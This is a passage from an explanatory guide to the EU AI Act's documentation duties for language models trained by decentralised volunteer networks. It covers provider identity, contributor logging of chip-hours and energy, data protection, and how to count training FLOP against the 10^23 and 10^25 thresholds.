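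There are two ways to avoid that result, and both would make the provider a collective of contributors who may not know each other's names. One is to read the definition so that developing a model is enough. The other is to say that the group had already released the model by leaving the parameters where anyone could download them, so the stranger only made a further copy. Putting a new name on the files does not make the stranger a developer, though retraining the model with more than a third of its original compute would make the stranger the provider of the modified version. The upload may not be a commercial activity in any case.

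The gap matters more once a business adopts the model. Under paragraphs 58 and 59, if a company outside the EU builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market. The original developer is still the provider, unless it had clearly excluded the EU. Here the original developer is a group that may have no address, and the European Commission does not say what happens in that case. The AI Office would probably start with the company, because it has an address. Before entering the EU market, the company should make its own estimate of the training compute from the model's published design and token count. It should also note whom it asked for the original records.

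### Are volunteers being asked for too much?

The definition can produce an unfair result. A volunteer coordinator may have to keep a record of electricity use that only the contributors could have measured, and risk a fine of up to €15 million, while a cloud firm that logged every chip-hour has no obligations under this part of the Act. Contributors can refuse to answer questions, and many will have left by the time the AI Office asks.

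Proportionality partly answers this objection. The requirements in Annex XI already vary with the model's size and risk, and the AI Act's recital on proportionality says that compliance should take account of the provider's size and should not cost small companies too much. The AI Office has also promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" to enforcement. A small project can therefore hope for a patient regulator, but it still has to supply the figures.

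A better answer is to use estimates, which Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms are acceptable in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The coordinator can estimate compute from the training record, then use it to estimate energy without seeing anyone's electricity bill. The energy figure will be rough, but the law does not require a metered one.

The Code of Practice also has an "N/A" option for energy use, though a coordinator should be slow to use it. A contributor who supplies machines is a "compute or hardware provider" in the ordinary sense, so the option appears to be open to decentralised projects. But it applies only if the model provider cannot estimate the energy used, and a coordinator who knows roughly which chips took part usually can. The model provider must also disclose what type of information it lacks. The entry for training compute has no "N/A" option.

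Many volunteer projects will never reach this point, because the open-source exemption removes the documentation duty from most freely published models. The projects that are not exempt are mainly those that charge for access or restrict their licences, and a project with customers has a weaker claim to be treated as a group of amateurs. The complaint is still largely valid for volunteer projects whose models pose systemic risk, because they are not exempt and their other obligations are far heavier than record-keeping.

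Coordinators also have influence over hardware owners, as long as they use it early. They write the terms on which machines join and can turn away owners who will not report what they run. Whether the law should place some of the duty to keep records directly on hardware owners is a separate question.

### What to settle in writing before training begins

A written agreement cannot by itself transfer the duty to keep the record, because the Commission will look at who developed and released the model. The parties can, however, use the agreement to ensure that the named provider is the one that develops and releases it. If two parties could still plausibly be the provider, the coordinator can ask the AI Office, which encourages informal contact with providers during training.

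The agreement should give the provider's legal name. The form in the Code of Practice has an entry for it, which providers show to the authorities and to companies that build on the model. The provider should also own the model's name, control the repository account and have the sole right to publish the first version. A group with no legal form can set up an association or ask a university or foundation to be the provider, but whichever body takes the role has to agree before the run starts, while it can still influence which records the project collects. The agreement should also say who takes over the records if the provider closes.

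The record keeper should be a named person with a deputy, because a job assigned to a whole team tends to be neglected after the release. This person needs access to the training record and authority to ask contributors for information. Under the Code, the work continues long after training. Signatories protect the documentation from unintended changes, keep old versions for the ten-year period, publish a contact address and normally take no more than 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. A project that might cross 10^25 FLOP has more roles to fill. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers of models with systemic risk must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough money,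 staff, information and computing resources.

A provider outside the EU also needs an authorised representative there before release, unless the open-source exemption applies. Article 3 of the AI Act (2024) requires the representative to be located or established in the EU and to have accepted a written mandate from the provider. A person or university in the EU that contributed to the training run is therefore not a representative without such a mandate.

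All this can fit on one page. For example, a Canadian company might coordinate a swarm and plan to offer the finished model only through its own paid website. On the page, the company would give its registered name as provider, state that only it may launch the model, name one employee as record keeper and another as deputy, and say where they will store the records for ten years. It would also name its EU representative and give the date the representative accepted the mandate. If no representative has accepted by the time the model is ready, the company should hold back the EU launch.

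## What each party can measure, and how to collect it

The provider's record keeper has to calculate compute and energy figures from measurements that other people hold. On the form in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), they report compute in FLOP and energy in megawatt-hours, each to at least two significant figures and with a description of the method. They also report training time, both in wall-clock days and in hardware days for each type of chip, such as H100 days and A100 days. Hardware days need only one significant figure, so the log behind them can be slightly inexact, but it has to cover every machine. A coordinator who logged only tokens and steps would have to ask the contributors which chips they used and for how long.

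### From the chip to the outside observer

The table lists the possible measuring points from the chip outwards. The errors are rough working values.

| Measuring point | What it shows | What it cannot show | Usual error | Reason to misstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters and driver | Chip model, memory, power draw | Power used by the rest of the machine | A few per cent under steady load, more when the load changes quickly | Payment that rises with the hardware supplied |
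| Contributor's operating system | When the training program ran | Electricity at the wall; anything the host of a rented machine hides | Seconds, if the clock is synchronised | Payment by the hour |
| Cloud bill or job scheduler | Chips reserved and for how long | How hard the chips worked; often energy too | One billing unit per session | Hiding a cheaper chip or an overcharge |
| Building's electricity meter | Everything the building used | Which machine or job used it | 1–2% on the total, far more on one machine's share | Privacy, or a lease that forbids the activity |
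| Coordinator's training record | Tokens, steps, accepted updates | Electricity; work that never reached the record | About 1%, plus any discarded work | Publicity rewards a high figure, legal thresholds a low one |
| Outside estimator | Rough totals from published facts | Pauses, failed work, undisclosed hardware | Tens of per cent, sometimes a factor of two or more | Little, beyond wanting a striking number |

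On recent Nvidia chips, the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the chip) keeps a running total of the energy used since it last loaded. The difference between the readings at the start and end of a session is the energy used in between. Restarting the machine resets the total to zero. The "GPU utilisation" percentage shown by Nvidia's monitoring tools measures the share of time the chip is active, not how close it runs to peak speed.

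Chip sensors don't measure the power used by the fans and main memory or lost in the power supply. A cheap plug-in meter captures all of these for a gaming computer at home, but it is no use for a server with eight B200s, which draws more than 10 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply.

Cloud bills and job schedulers (the programs that share out a supercomputer's chips among its users) are usually the best source of chip-hours, because the owner needs the same numbers for its own accounts. They count reserved time, so an hour spent waiting for a missing file still counts. Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputing centres use, can also log energy per job if the centre has switched that feature on. The result is reliable only if no other job was using the same machine.

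Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all give cloud customers tools to track their use, but that the industry has no standard way of documenting compute. A coordinator whose contributors rent from three clouds should expect three reports that are not directly comparable. The hardware owner can produce such a report without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that compute providers could potentially verify usage without access to proprietary information.

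A building's electricity meter is most useful when training makes up much of the load. An RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, drawing 384 watts around the clock uses about 9 kilowatt-hours a day, close to what a typical European household uses for everything else. Comparing a month's bill with the bill for the same month a year earlier would give a usable check on that contributor. In an office block or a data centre, the same card would use too small a share of the total to notice.

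The coordinator's own record can be slightly wrong even when nobody misreports. In the Pluralis-8B run, a newly arrived machine processed real text for 100 steps while its training software warmed up, without adding to the step count. Avraham and colleagues report that by the end of the run, the step counters for different parts of the model differed by 540 steps out of 60,000, or 0.9%. A coordinator who multiplied the lowest counter by the batch size would have undercounted the tokens by about 0.9%.

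Outsiders can estimate chip-hours from published facts. Lidin and colleagues report that each Covenant-72B participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per inner step, with 30 inner steps in a round of about 21 minutes. With an average of 16.9 accepted participants, that is about 200 million tokens a round. The full 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days of continuous training. At eight B200s each, the accepted participants supplied about 260,000 chip-hours. Counting the average of 24.4 active participants instead raises the estimate to 380,000. Both estimates leave out pauses, and both are too low if some participants used more than eight chips.

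### How real projects tracked their contributors

The INTELLECT-1 training run was small enough to monitor closely. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), it had 30 contributors over 42 days, starting with 4 nodes and later running on up to 14. Each node sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent nothing for six seconds. Nodes also sent a final message, called a "deathrattle", when they left deliberately and, where possible, when they crashed. The public could follow the run on a dashboard.

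That gives good arrival and departure times but does not identify the hardware owners. The acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face and people known only by an online handle, but not the hours each supplied. Anyone seeking electricity data from the people listed by handle would now have to identify them first.

INTELLECT-1 also used machine time that a count of training steps would not include. Whenever a node joined, all the others paused while it downloaded the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. When 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, the team restarted from a saved copy of the model, so any training done after that copy was saved used electricity but did not contribute to the final model.

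Psyche, Nous Research's network, keeps its run state on a blockchain. The authority on that state is the "coordinator", which Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes as a smart contract, a program that the blockchain executes. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes central screening of compute providers for the test network, with open joining to follow. The 40-billion-parameter Consilience run took place on that test network, and Lidin and colleagues class it as open only to approved participants. A blockchain record is hard to alter, but it does not by itself contain power readings. Nous Research has since started training several models in parallel, so a contributor's log needs to record the model trained in each hour.

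Covenant-72B also left public records. Participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage that the whole network could read, and scoring software selected up to 20 updates per round. The count of at least 70 participants is based on identifiers registered on the Bittensor blockchain. The true number may be higher, because identifiers can change owner and Lidin and colleagues tracked only the identifiers.

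Pluralis kept the most detailed records. Its admission service stored each contributor's account, machines, assigned part of the model and recent activity. Before letting a machine in, the service checked its memory and connection and confirmed that it was running unmodified software. Admitted machines listed themselves in a shared directory, where entries expired unless renewed. The directory kept no history, so a monitoring program regularly copied it into a permanent database. Each machine also sent measurements such as chip activity and batches processed to a server that Pluralis ran.

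The number of contributors to a training run depends on what you count. Pluralis received join requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. It approved 695 requests, logged 669 joins and counted 330 contributor nodes, of which about 61 were connected at any one time. None of these figures is the number of people, so a log needs separate identifiers for the person, the machine and the session.

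A chip inventory taken on the first day would also have gone out of date. Between late May and late June, the RTX 4090 fell from about 32% of the contributed machines to about 9%, while the newer RTX 5090 rose from 17% to 31%. Calculating hardware days per chip type therefore requires records of which chips were in use on each date.

Coordinators should log their own machines in the same format. Pluralis alone ran the first and last parts of the model, and those parts had 30% of the run's total chip capacity. It also supplied four machines for each part in between. The run used a further 745 programs to pass text between the machines. These programs needed no GPU, so a log of only GPUs would have missed their electricity use. Pluralis published a measured total of 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP for the run, about a fifth more than the rule of thumb gives.

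### What each contributor should report

The training software should collect nearly all of this automatically, because people forget and mistype. When a machine joins, it should send an opening record with:

- random codes for the run, the contributor, the machine and the session;
- the chip model, the number of chips, their memory and the unique identifier that each chip's driver reports;
- the part of the model that the machine holds;
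- whether the contributor owns the machine or rents it, and from whom;
- the country or electricity grid region;
- the source of the power readings (chip sensor, plug-in meter, server meter or none).

After that, it should send a report every ten minutes with:

- the report's number in the sequence, and the start and end of the interval in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC);
- the machine's status: waiting, synchronising, training or paused;
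- total tokens processed since the session began;
- total energy since the session began, and average power over the interval.

A closing record adds the stop time, the final totals and the reason for leaving, if the machine has time to send one.

When a network splits a model across machines, it matters which part of the model each token count comes from. In Pluralis-8B, every token passed through seven groups of machines in turn, so adding up every machine's token count would have given seven times the true number.

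The status field separates connected time from working time. A contributor's machine that joined Pluralis-8B with an outdated copy spent its first 400 steps, or about five and a half hours at roughly 50 seconds a step, receiving updates without processing any text. If all 669 joins had gone through the full period, this catch-up time would have taken up 7 or 8% of the contributors' machine time. Those hours belong in the energy figure, but multiplying them by a training speed would overstate the FLOP count.

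Running totals are safer than amounts per interval, because if one report goes missing, the next one still includes its tokens and energy. A report every ten minutes is frequent enough. If a full ten minutes of data had been lost at each of the 607 departures from Pluralis-8B, the total loss would have been about 100 machine-hours out of some 49,000, or 0.2%. Sixty machines reporting at that rate for 40 days would produce about 350,000 records, which would easily fit on a memory stick. A coordinator who wants to detect departures sooner can also have each machine send a short "still here" signal every minute.

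Plain text with one record per line works well, since any later record keeper will be able to open it. JSON, a common format that labels every value, is a good choice. A report from a single RTX 5090, with invented values, might look like this:

```
{"run":"demo-pretrain", "contributor":"c-0147", "machine":"m-0312",
 "session":"s-0009", "report":81,
 "from":"2026-05-28T13:20:00Z", "to":"2026-05-28T13:30:00Z",
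 "status":"training", "tokens_total":534600000,
 "energy_total_wh":5184, "power_avg_w":384, "power_source":"chip"}
```

A machine that cannot measure power should leave the energy fields empty. A zero would look like a reading and pull the average down.

### Terms for joining a run

The joining terms can be short, and the software can display them before it connects. A lawyer should adapt the following sample to the project and the country:

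> 1. You own this machine, or its owner allows you to use it for this run. If you rent it, you will name the rental company.
> 2. While connected, the software reports your chips, working times, tokens processed, power readings and country or grid region every ten minutes. You will not alter these reports.
> 3. If you supply machines on behalf of other people, you will give us a list of the machines. Only one of you will report each machine.
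> 4. You will keep your cloud bills or meter readings for this run until six months after it ends, and send us the relevant parts if we ask.
> 5. You will give us a working contact address and tell us if it changes.
> 6. We will use this information to run the training, check reports and document the model's compute and energy. We may publish totals, but not your name, internet address or individual readings unless you agree.
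> 7. We will delete your internet address 90 days after your last session, and your contact details once the documentation is final, unless the law requires us to keep them longer.

Some volunteers will object to the fourth term. A project can limit it to contributors above a certain size, since a few large suppliers often account for most of the hours. A network that pays its contributors can hold back a small part of the payment until it receives the closing record.

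### Asking a cloud firm or supercomputing centre for data

The best time to ask is before booking the machines. A centre may have to switch on energy logging in advance, and it may delete detailed readings once it has closed its accounts. The contributor who holds the account usually has to make the request, because the firm has no contract with the coordinator. A suitable message would be:

> We are documenting the compute and energy used to train an AI model. For each job or machine on the attached list, please send us:
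> - the chip model and the number of chips reserved;
> - start and end times in UTC, with any interruptions;
> - whether other customers shared the machine;
> - the energy the machine used, in kilowatt-hours, and whether you measured or estimated it;
> - your usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at that site, and whether the energy figure already includes it;
> - the country or grid region of the site.
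>
> We do not need information about other customers. If you cannot provide an item, please tell us which one and why.

The last sentence gives the provider something to file even if the firm refuses. A dated refusal helps justify an "N/A" for energy under the Code. Chip-hours alone are still useful because they are often enough for an estimate.

### Gaps, hidden chips and double counting

When a machine disconnects without warning, its reports stop without a closing record. The coordinator should close the session at the last report received, mark it as incomplete and still count it in the totals. If the machine comes back, it starts a new session because its counters may have reset. Many sessions ending in the same minute suggest a fault at a cloud provider or in the coordinator's own system. Pluralis's monitoring program was offline for a time in May, just before outside contributors joined.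 Contributors' software should therefore keep a local copy of its reports and resend any that the coordinator has not acknowledged.

A rented machine may not contain the chip on the invoice. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, explain that a customer sees only a model name, a region and a price. The rental company or a reseller could substitute another chip, move the job later or misstate the location. In an ordinary log, signs of a substituted chip are a memory size that does not match the chip model, or far fewer tokens per second than other machines with the same chip. Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that measures how quickly different parts of a chip reach its memory, and used the patterns to distinguish three generations of data-centre chip. They also used network delays to place one rented machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed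 data centre. A host can refuse to run such a program, so a project that wants to use one should require it in its joining terms.

People also report wrong locations by mistake. One of the 169 measuring stations in that location test returned a signal faster than physically possible from its registered position, so someone had entered the position incorrectly.

Double counting is most likely when a contributor resells capacity. Suppose a company rents 50 machines and connects them to a run, and some of the machines' owners have also registered as contributors. If both the company and the owners report, the same chip-hours enter the log twice. The clearest sign is duplicate chip identifiers with overlapping times. Double counting may also show up in the token total, because contributors' tokens, adjusted for the part of the model each machine holds, should not exceed the number the coordinator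 sent out. The coordinator should keep the record from whoever is closest to the hardware and link the other record to it, in case the two disagree about power.

The opposite mistake is to merge two contributors into one. Several people at a university may share an internet address, and an identifier on a network such as Bittensor may pass to a new owner with different chips. A sudden change of chip model or speed under the same identifier should start a new machine record.

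Clock errors show up as sessions that end before they begin, or as tokens that arrive before the machine joined. Most come from time zones. INTELLECT-1 ran from 10 October to 22 November 2024, so European and American clocks both went back an hour during the run, on different weekends. A session that spanned the change would have appeared an hour too short if recorded in local time. Recording times in UTC avoids this. The coordinator's server should also stamp each report on arrival, and the software should measure durations with the computer's internal timer, which does not jump when someone corrects the clock. A clock that is always wrong by an hour barely affects chip-hours, but it will misalign its records with those of a meter that records every 15 minutes.

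### Keeping the records and protecting contributors

The Code of Practice's ten-year period for keeping old versions of the documentation starts when the model is released on the EU market, not on the date of each version. If a model is released in March 2027, the provider can delete every version in March 2037, including one it replaced only the year before. The Code doesn't set a period for keeping the raw logs behind the form, but a provider that deletes them all will struggle to explain its figures later in the ten-year period.

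The logs contain personal data, which is a reason not to keep everything. A home internet address can identify a household, and a power log shows when somebody's computer was on. In the 2016 *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a changing internet address can be personal data if the party holding it has legal means of finding out whose it is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, tell people what they collect and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code's compute and energy entries do not require the machines' locations, so a country or grid region is enough for the log.

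One workable arrangement is to split the records into three files:

- **Connection data**, including internet addresses, for running the network and spotting duplicates. The coordinator deletes each address 90 days after the contributor's last session.
- **Contact details**, linked to the random contributor codes and stored separately with restricted access. The coordinator deletes them when the documentation is final, unless tax or payment rules require longer storage.
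- **The measurement log**, with codes instead of names, plus the monthly totals for each chip type and country. The provider keeps this for the full ten years.

The measurement log may still count as personal data while someone can link its codes to people. Even without that link, a lone contributor in a small country may be recognisable, in which case the provider should merge that country into a larger region before archiving the log. Random codes are better than hashed IP addresses, because IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses and a computer can hash them all to find the match.

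Pluralis's public dashboard offered live measurements for any node, which helps contributors confirm that their machines are working but also shows strangers when each machine is running. A project can avoid this by showing contributors their own readings after login and publishing only totals. Home locations, internet addresses and power readings should never go on a blockchain, because the coordinator may be unable to delete them later. The project can publish a dated fingerprint of the finished log there. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character, so an outsider can use it years later to confirm that the provider's archive is still the original.

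## Counting operations from the training record

The architecture-based estimate of training compute needs only two numbers from the training record: how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trained on. The European Commission accepts this method as well as one based on chip-hours, provided that the total is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Its formula for ordinary language models (paragraph 132) is:

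C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer multiplies that list by its matrices. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

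The "backward pass" starts from the prediction error and works back through the layers, with two calculations of the same size for every matrix. One finds how the error depends on the matrix's own parameters, so that the program can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers from the previous layer, so that the program can adjust that layer too. Each calculation takes 2 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to 6.

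The formula leaves out smaller operations, such as rescaling numbers between layers, which Erben and colleagues consider too few to matter. It also doesn't adjust for precision. Under paragraph 125 of the guidelines, an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

Some kinds of training don't require 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If a project freezes part of a model and trains only the rest, it skips the first of the two backward calculations for the frozen parameters, which then require 4 FLOP each per token. Suppose a team adds 1 billion new parameters to Covenant-72B, freezes the original 72.7 billion and trains on 10 billion tokens. The correct total is about 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting only the new parameters would give 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a fiftieth of that.

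Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, often compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. The copy makes a forward pass on every token, which raises the compute to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The total is usually tiny. Erben and colleagues estimate 5 × 10^20 FLOP for this phase of Tülu 405B, a model whose original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Long contexts

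The formula also omits two steps of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, because they use no parameters. In every layer, the program compares the current token with each earlier token and then combines information from them. Both steps take more operations as the text gets longer.

For each earlier token, the comparison and the blending cost about 2 FLOP each per unit of the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). On average, a token has half the context before it. Including the backward pass, the extra cost is therefore:

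6 × layers × context length × width, in FLOP per token

INTELLECT-1 has 42 layers and a width of 4,096, and trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The correction is 8.5 × 10^9 FLOP per token, which adds 14% to the 6 × 10^10 given by the simple formula. Some software also computes the half of the comparisons that the model ignores, which doubles the correction to 28%. Covenant-72B is much wider and used sequences of only 2,048 tokens, so its correction is under 2%.

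For most projects this correction is small. About 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula and a detailed count differed by only about 6%. But a coordinator whose total is close to a threshold should make the correction. If INTELLECT-1 had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the simple formula would have given 9 × 10^22 FLOP and the corrected one just over 10^23. If all its training had used 131,072-token sequences, attention would have required more than twice as many operations as everything else.

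According to a footnote in the guidelines, the correction is negligible if a model is "large" enough, meaning that its number of *parameters* is well above one twelfth of the context length. This test is of no practical use as written, because with a context of 8,192 tokens, any model with more than a few thousand parameters would pass. The Commission probably meant the model's *width*, for which the arithmetic works.

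### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called "experts". P should be the number of parameters active for one token, as in the estimate for Marin. The coordinator calculates this by adding the parameters that every token uses to those of the experts chosen for each token.

A hypothetical model with 3 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 500 million each has 35 billion parameters in total. Each token uses four experts, so only 5 billion parameters are active. Over 2 trillion training tokens, the active count gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total count gives 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would wrongly put the model above the 10^23 threshold.

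The wording of the guidelines makes this mistake easy to make. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft, defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass". The final text defines it as the "total number of model parameters", but offers the formula only for dense models. A mixture-of-experts project can instead use paragraph 131, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. An expert performs no operations for tokens that aren't routed to it, so the result is the same as with active parameters.

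### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. One model in the Commission's worked examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A coordinator who used the size of the dataset as D would have undercounted by a factor of 164.

Readers can check a published token count against the run's other settings. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1 trained on 1 trillion tokens and that step 74,700 came about 80% of the way through, so the run had some 93,000 steps. If each node processed 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, a node present for the whole run would have processed 98 billion tokens. Reaching 1 trillion would then take an average of about ten nodes, which is plausible for a run that started with 4 and peaked at 14.

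The token counts for Covenant-72B agree less closely. Lidin and colleagues report about 1.1 trillion tokens after 6,190 rounds, but multiplying 192 sequences, 2,048 tokens, 30 inner steps, 16.9 accepted contributors and 6,190 rounds gives 1.23 trillion, 12% more. Perhaps some contributors processed less than the standard amount in a round. A coordinator with the full log could check by adding up the tokens processed for each accepted update. The higher count would give 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10^23, which would not change the model's legal position.

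| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 6PD | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Attention correction | 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 8.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Corrected total | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Compared with 10^23 | 68% | 4.9 times |
| Compared with 10^25 | 0.7% | 4.9% |

These totals cover pretraining. The chat version of Covenant-72B was fine-tuned on a further 14.8 billion tokens, which adds 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or a little over 1%.

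### What the Commission counts

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so the 10^23 test uses this narrower total. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative total, which generally includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", so the 10^25 test uses this wider total.

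The European Commission names two kinds of work that belong in the cumulative total besides ordinary training:

- **Synthetic data that is not public.** The provider counts the forward passes that generated it, at 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model per token. This includes discarded samples. If a project generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100.
- **Weights from other models.** If a provider merges or averages several models, or starts from an existing one, it counts the compute that trained those weights.

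It also lists work that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts at synthetic data;
- training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning;
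- recomputing activations. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again in the backward pass, which can add another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The 6PD formula already omits this work.

The draft excluded everything done before the main pretraining run. Under the final text, the timing does not matter. A small trial run is exempt if the team only learned from it, but it counts if the main run started from its weights.

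INTELLECT-1's later training shows how much these rules can matter. After pretraining, the team did 16 fine-tuning runs of 1 to 3.3 billion tokens each and 8 preference-training runs, then 16 merges among the resulting models. The fine-tuning runs together add at most about 5% to the total, and those that contributed nothing to the final model can probably be left out as experiments. The merged models share the same pretraining, which should be counted only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend. A coordinator who counted it separately for each of two merged models would get 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and wrongly conclude that INTELLECT-1 had passed the 10^23 test.

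The team also used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B as a teacher. Training that teacher took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold, and none of it counts towards INTELLECT-1. Generating the teacher's outputs took about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, more than 13 times the compute needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model on the same token. The compute used to generate the outputs appears to be exempt because the team published them. It would have counted towards the cumulative total if they had stayed private.

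That exemption may not cover synthetic data that a project generated and published itself. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text, but a project can identify data it generated. The guidelines also do not explain whether the exemption applies if the project publishes the data only after training. It is safer to count the operations used to generate such data towards the 10^25 threshold.

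### Rejected updates, lost work and repeated batches

The Commission wrote its list for developers that control their own machines. The list does not mention several kinds of work common in decentralised runs, so the answers below are interpretations of paragraphs 118 to 122, and the AI Office could disagree with them.

| Work | Training compute (10^23 test) | Cumulative training compute (10^25 test) |
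|---|---|---|
| Updates that the coordinator rejected | Leave out | Count if the contributor did real training |
| Steps lost when a run returned to a saved copy | Leave out | Probably leave out |
| A batch computed twice, with the second result used only as a check | Count once | Probably count once |
| A batch computed twice, with both results averaged into the model | Count twice | Count twice |
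| Attempts generated for reinforcement learning | Unclear | Count, including discarded attempts, unless public |

**Rejected updates** are the hardest case. They never changed the model's parameters, so they fall outside the narrower definition. For the cumulative total, the nearest example in the guidelines is generating 100 samples and keeping 10. The Commission counts all 100 because generating them was necessary to select the best. A coordinator that receives 24 good updates and accepts the best 20 is doing much the same thing. The comparison does not apply if the coordinator rejected an update because the contributor had copied it or had not trained, since there was then little or no useful work to count.

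The Covenant-72B training run accepted an average of 16.9 of the 24.4 updates it received each round. If the contributors whose updates were rejected each did a full round of training, their work took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which raises the total from 4.8 × 10^23 to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Some of this work may still have affected the model, because each contributor's software carried the unsent part of its changes into later rounds.

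**Lost work** is easier to leave out. The steps that INTELLECT-1 lost when it returned to a saved copy did not shape the finished model. They are not quite a failed experiment either, since nobody ran them to learn something. The amount is usually too small to matter much. One full cycle of 100 steps on 12 nodes took about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.1% of the run. The software's counting method matters more. A step counter that returns to its earlier value after a restart counts the repeated steps once, while a running total of tokens that never goes back counts them twice.

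**Repeated batches** resemble recomputed activations, because the second calculation produces nothing new. They also resemble an evaluation if the coordinator only compares the two results. A strict reader could object that the check is more than diagnostic, because it decides which updates enter the model. If the project repeats 5% of its batches, counting the repeats adds about 5% to the total. If it repeats every batch, counting them roughly doubles the total, and the coordinator should ask the AI Office whether to include them.

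**Reinforcement learning** can produce the largest difference between the two totals. In INTELLECT-2, generating attempts took four times as much compute as training on them, so including generation multiplies the compute counted for that phase by five. One reason to leave generation out of the narrower total is that it does not itself change any parameters. But Erben and colleagues would count such work as part of training, because the attempts come from the current version of the model and exist only to train it.

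The choice of total can determine whether the law applies. Suppose a network pretrains a model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, then uses another 3 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic text for fine-tuning. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^23, but the indicative 10^23 test uses the narrower total, which excludes generating the text and is about 8 × 10^22. On this interpretation, the model does not meet the test.

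A coordinator can decide later which operations to count if the software keeps separate token totals for accepted updates, rejected updates, abandoned steps, repeated batches and generated text. For the 10^25 test, it makes sense to include the doubtful items. This may lead to an unnecessary conversation with the AI Office, but leaving them out may mean missing the two-week deadline for notification.

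### Does narrow counting create loopholes?

A stricter approach would count nearly everything a project spends. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for regulators:

1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Exclude what others spent on existing resources that are openly available.
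3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which can trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

Their main objection is that developers will exploit a narrow count. Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a powerful teacher model and then uses less compute to train a second model on its outputs. The second model inherits much of the teacher's ability, but a narrow count includes only the second model's training. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which it partly learned. They also object to leaving out abandoned branches of development and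 recomputed activations, because the developer performed those operations.

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with the Commission's draft and approved of one point, because they understood the draft to count teacher models. The final guidelines expressly exclude the training of teachers, so the criticism applies more strongly to them than to the draft. A company could train a teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, never release it, and have an open network train a student on its outputs with 10^24 FLOP. The company would count the student's training and, if the outputs were private, the teacher's forward passes, but none of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

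The second principle would close this gap without affecting INTELLECT-1, whose teacher was another company's openly available model. Casper and colleagues also suggest counting open resources that the developer released shortly before the project, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model, continue training it, and leave the earlier compute out of the count.

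The principles do not fit decentralised training very well. Casper and colleagues define a developer as one entity or several in a formal partnership, and acknowledge in a footnote that detailed standards will have to deal with crowdsourced development. Strangers who join a swarm are not formal partners, so it is unclear whether the developer "spends" the compute they donate. A cost threshold would have a similar weakness, because a volunteer run might cost its coordinator almost nothing.

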